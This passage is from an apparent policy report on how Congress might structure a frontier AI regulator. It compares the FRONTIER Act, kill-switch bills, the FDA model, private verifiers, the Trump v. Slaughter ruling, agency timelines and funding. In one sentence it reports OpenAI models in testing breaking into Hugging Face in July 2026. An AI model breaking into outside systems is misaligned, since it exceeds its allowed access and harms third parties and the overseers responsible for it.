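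The earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have put conflicting mandates into law, because the centre's purposes would have included both speeding up the adoption of AI and measuring its risks to national security. Critics were more concerned about the draft's limits on state laws. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called it the best federal framework yet but argued that those limits made it worse than no law. Three Democrats who lead a House commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, rejected the draft two days after its release (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act limits states on fewer subjects, but its sponsors still aim it at the New York and California laws.

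Lieu's alternative, the AI Kill Switch Act, would put the Homeland Security Department in charge of emergencies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Energy Department (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it already has classified facilities and very large computers.

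Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the bill, wanted the House to start amending it in September and to add rules on containing models. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

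Democrats will then control both houses, and members have begun to prepare. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that two House Democrats and a Republican are forming an AI safety group. Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee of both houses, modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. That precedent is mixed, because the Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep its cooling tests from that committee.

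### The arguments over a separate agency

A separate agency's main advantage is that its head, unlike the commerce secretary, would not also be responsible for the success of American business. A commerce secretary could deal with an alarming test result in private, as the Atomic Energy Commission's leaders could with a dispute over reactor safety. An agency with one job is also easier to hold to account, because its head could not cite other priorities if Congress asked why a model reached the market. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made consumer protection its main business, which seven older agencies with similar powers had not done.

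One argument against a new American agency is the shortage of qualified staff. Only a few hundred specialists in the world have tested frontier models for a government. The agency would have to recruit from the same pool as the existing centre and might take all of the centre's staff. It would also have to replace the lawyers and access to classified intelligence that the Commerce Department provides, and it would be a conspicuous target. A hostile president can quietly deprive an office within a department of resources, but the CFPB's experience suggests that being a separate agency offers little protection.

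Other critics fear that the agency would be too slow, citing familiar complaints about the NRC, or too friendly to the companies. The fear of capture dates back at least to May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate panel that a new agency should license the most capable models. Opponents suspected that a licence would mainly keep out smaller rivals. According to Newsweek, Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, made the broader charge that technology executives write the rules for their own industry and fund the politicians who pass them. He was responding to a promise by Anthropic's chief executive to campaign for strong AI laws.

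The FRONTIER Act addresses the worry about smaller rivals by sparing them its heaviest duties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one sponsor, Scott Franklin, saying that the act covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. But wherever Congress placed it, a regulator that oversees so few companies would depend on them for information and recruits, and would be likely to hear from few people who disagree with them.

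### The drug regulator as a model

Many advocates of a strict regulator have the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind. Daniel Carpenter, who developed the theory that agencies earn autonomy through reputation, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They described the FDA's method as "approval regulation", in which a company has to run experiments that meet a minimum standard and the government uses the results to decide whether to allow sales of the product. The approach is attractive for AI because the developer bears the burden of proof, whereas under most other kinds of regulation officials have to show that something is wrong.

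Carpenter and Ezell concluded that a simple copy would fit frontier AI badly, for several reasons:

- Officials would struggle to define the product. A drug is a fixed substance, but developers keep updating a model and customers connect it to new tools.
- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms, whereas drug trials measure known kinds of side effect in known numbers of patients.
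- The harm can spread to people who never used the model.
- Many companies share responsibility, including the developer, the firms that adapt its model and those that build products on it.

They left open the option of requiring approval later, because they thought other forms of AI regulation and better testing methods could teach governments enough to overcome some of these difficulties. A further difficulty has appeared since they wrote. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so a decision at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

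Speed is another obstacle. The FDA aims to review a standard new drug in about ten months. If an AI regulator took that long and companies put out 20 major models a year, the number waiting at any time would be:

20 × 10/12 ≈ 17 models

If each test took six weeks, as assumed earlier in the staffing estimate, the queue would be two or three models. An AI regulator could therefore copy the FDA's legal veto only if its tests took weeks instead of months.

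The FDA is also poor evidence for separation. It belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, and the president can dismiss its commissioner at will. Drug companies' fees have paid for many of its reviewers since 1992, and fees from the industries it regulates now provide nearly half its budget. Its authority came from decades of work and from scandals that led Congress to strengthen it, and a new agency could not gain the same authority by adopting the same legal form.

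### Public and private testers

The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the checking to private verifiers. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues drew on nine auditing systems from other high-risk industries and recommended that governments themselves run the safety tests that require access to a model's inner workings. Their reasons were the size of the risk, the sensitivity of the information and the expense of checking a developer's claims. They thought private auditors under public oversight could review a company's management and security and run tests that need only an ordinary customer's access. A large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for the government's share of this work.

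Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reaches a similar view for a different reason. It argues that the government has to do the work at first because no independent private market exists yet. The FRONTIER Act would instead begin with private verifiers, and each of the largest developers would hire its own. Companies also hire the auditors who check their accounts, and they can usually switch to another auditor.

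The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bill includes sensible safeguards against this problem. A verifier would have to prove its independence from the industry. It would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had reported the fault and the developer had ignored it. Congress's auditor would report on the market every year. But the under secretary's office would have to enforce these safeguards with no budget of its own. Writing about a proposal from OpenAI in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) makes the general point that a testing requirement constrains companies only as far as the agency behind it has the capacity to test.

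### What the Supreme Court left of independence

In 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission. The law let a president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. A 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, had upheld that protection. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the protection by six votes to three and overruled the precedent. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone else who uses it.

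The commission writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them. A strong frontier AI regulator would do the same, so Congress almost certainly cannot protect its leaders from dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably dismiss the members of dozens of other commissions at will, including the energy commission, one of Khanna's models. Another of his models, the NRC, had lost some independence even before the ruling. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* reports that the White House gave its budget office a say over the NRC's rules in 2025.

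The Federal Reserve is the exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the justices voted five to four to uphold its governors' protection from removal, because of the long tradition of keeping monetary policy out of politics. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) explains that the majority also barred Congress from giving the Federal Reserve regulatory powers remote from monetary policy, so Congress cannot protect an AI regulator by placing it there. Congress can probably still fund an AI regulator the way it funds the CFPB, since the court approved that arrangement in 2024 and neither new case concerned funding.

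Congress also keeps several indirect tools. It can require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members before a commission may act, or more than a simple majority vote. If a five-member commission had three members from the president's party and needed four votes for any decision, at least one member from the other party would have to agree. The Congressional Research Service warned that such rules could make an agency slow or unable to act. For example, the Federal Election Commission, which needs four votes out of six, had too few members to act for most of the time between September 2019 and December 2020.

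These tools are also better at preventing bad decisions than at preventing neglect. In 2025 the CFPB's head stopped bringing cases, and a stricter voting rule would not have prevented that. It might even have made inaction easier, because a president who wants a weak regulator can leave seats empty.

Congress might be able to give a secure fixed term to the head of an institute that only tests models and publishes the results. The court left open whether Congress can protect officials who exercise no executive power, and it tied that power to acting against private parties, so the institute would need to have no power to make rules, demand models or issue fines. Nobody has tried this, and a court could disagree. Congress could also place testers in the legislative branch, beside the auditors at the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot dismiss. Either arrangement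 would give the testers more independence but no enforcement powers.

The ruling applies only to the federal government. Britain and the EU can still give a regulator's head a protected term, and so can American states if their own constitutions allow it.

### From law to first case

Congress would also have to decide how long it can wait. The table compares three regulators with the pace of model releases, again assuming 20 major releases a year. The last column is the number of months divided by 12 and multiplied by 20.

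| Regulator | Law | Opened | First formal step against a company | Months from law to that step | Major models released in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB | July 2010 | July 2011 | Order against Capital One, July 2012 | 24 | 40 |
| Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority | June 2012 | September 2012 | Order halting work to restart the Monju reactor, May 2013 | 11 | 18 |
| EU AI Office | August 2024, when the AI Act took force | June 2024 | Formal requests for information, August 2026 | 24 | 40 |

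The dates are not perfectly comparable. The Monju order was the Japanese authority's first prominent one, but the authority may have taken smaller steps earlier. The European requests were much milder than an order, and the Commission had not issued an order by the end of November. The delays also had different causes. Japan was fastest because it moved existing staff into a new organisation. The CFPB had to recruit most of its people, while the AI Office already existed but had to wait for a date set in the Act.

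If Congress created a separate AI regulator in the autumn of 2027 and it kept to the CFPB's schedule, it would bring its first case in the autumn of 2029. An office inside the Commerce Department would not necessarily be much quicker. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have a year to publish their first safety plans, and about 20 major models would come out in that time. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, would add a commission with six months to make a first report, but she also wants the government to start reviewing models for safety right away. Immediate reviews matter more for the timetable, because the existing centre could do them while Congress debates where to house the work permanently.

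Japan's shortcut of transferring existing staff is hardly available to the United States. The American centre has perhaps 40 people, enough to start a new agency but not to staff it fully.

### Features that any regulator could have

Several qualities people want from a separate agency do not depend on separation, because legislators could write them into the law for an office in a ministry, a split-off regulator or a new body.

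| Feature | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Own funding | Judges kept money flowing to the CFPB when its head asked for none | Legislators give up a yearly check on the regulator |
| Hiring exemptions | AISI recruited over 100 technical staff in less than three years | Higher pay and frequent departures |
| Right of access to models | Anthropic reportedly withheld a model from AISI, which had no power to insist | Companies become more guarded |
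| Duty to publish | The American testing centre's reports on models stopped in June 2026 and no law required them | Details could help attackers |
| Fixed terms | American agencies whose leaders had them lasted longer | A poor head is harder to replace |
| Separation from promotion | American and Japanese nuclear promoters lost their say over safety decisions | Duplicate administration and slower sharing of information |

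The evidence is strongest for hiring exemptions. The British institute and the CFPB used them and recruited quickly, while Spain's agency went through ordinary competitions and took more than 15 months to fill 15 posts. Exemptions are also cheap compared with what developers spend. Paying 100 specialists $100,000 a year more than the normal federal ceiling would cost $10 million a year, though that equals the American centre's entire current budget.

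Fees could cover this and much more. If five very large developers shared a budget of $100 million, each would pay $20 million a year. The FRONTIER Act's top tier starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, so the fee would be at most 0.6% of such a company's AI spending. Secure funding did not keep the CFPB working, but the law should at least set the amount by formula so that neither the companies nor a hostile director can reduce it.

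There is less evidence for a right of access, because the European Commission has not yet announced that it has used its own. The prospect of compulsion may still have encouraged companies' voluntary offers to European officials in 2026. A regulator with this right would also have to protect what it sees, since a thief could learn as much from its files as from the developer's. Testing on the company's own machines reduces that risk but leaves the company in control of the test conditions.

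A duty to publish would cost almost nothing and would have made the biggest difference in Washington in 2026. The law could require a short public summary of every test within a set number of weeks and a full version for a legislative committee. Officials could withhold dangerous details but would have to tell the committee when they did. In Ireland's privacy cases, other European regulators raised fines that the public might otherwise have thought adequate, which shows why outside scrutiny matters. A company might share less with testers who must report on it, which is a reason to pair this duty with a right of access.

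Fixed terms now help least in the United States, because a five-year term without protection from dismissal only sets the latest date by which a head must leave. In Britain, a fixed term would still give AISI's director some standing to disagree with a prime minister.

Congress could separate AI regulation from promotion without creating a new agency. It could write the testing centre into law with no duty to speed up the adoption of AI, and give that duty to another part of the Commerce Department. The two teams would still share a secretary, as the Atomic Energy Commission's teams shared their commissioners. The separation would therefore be weaker, but it would take effect on the day the president signed the bill.
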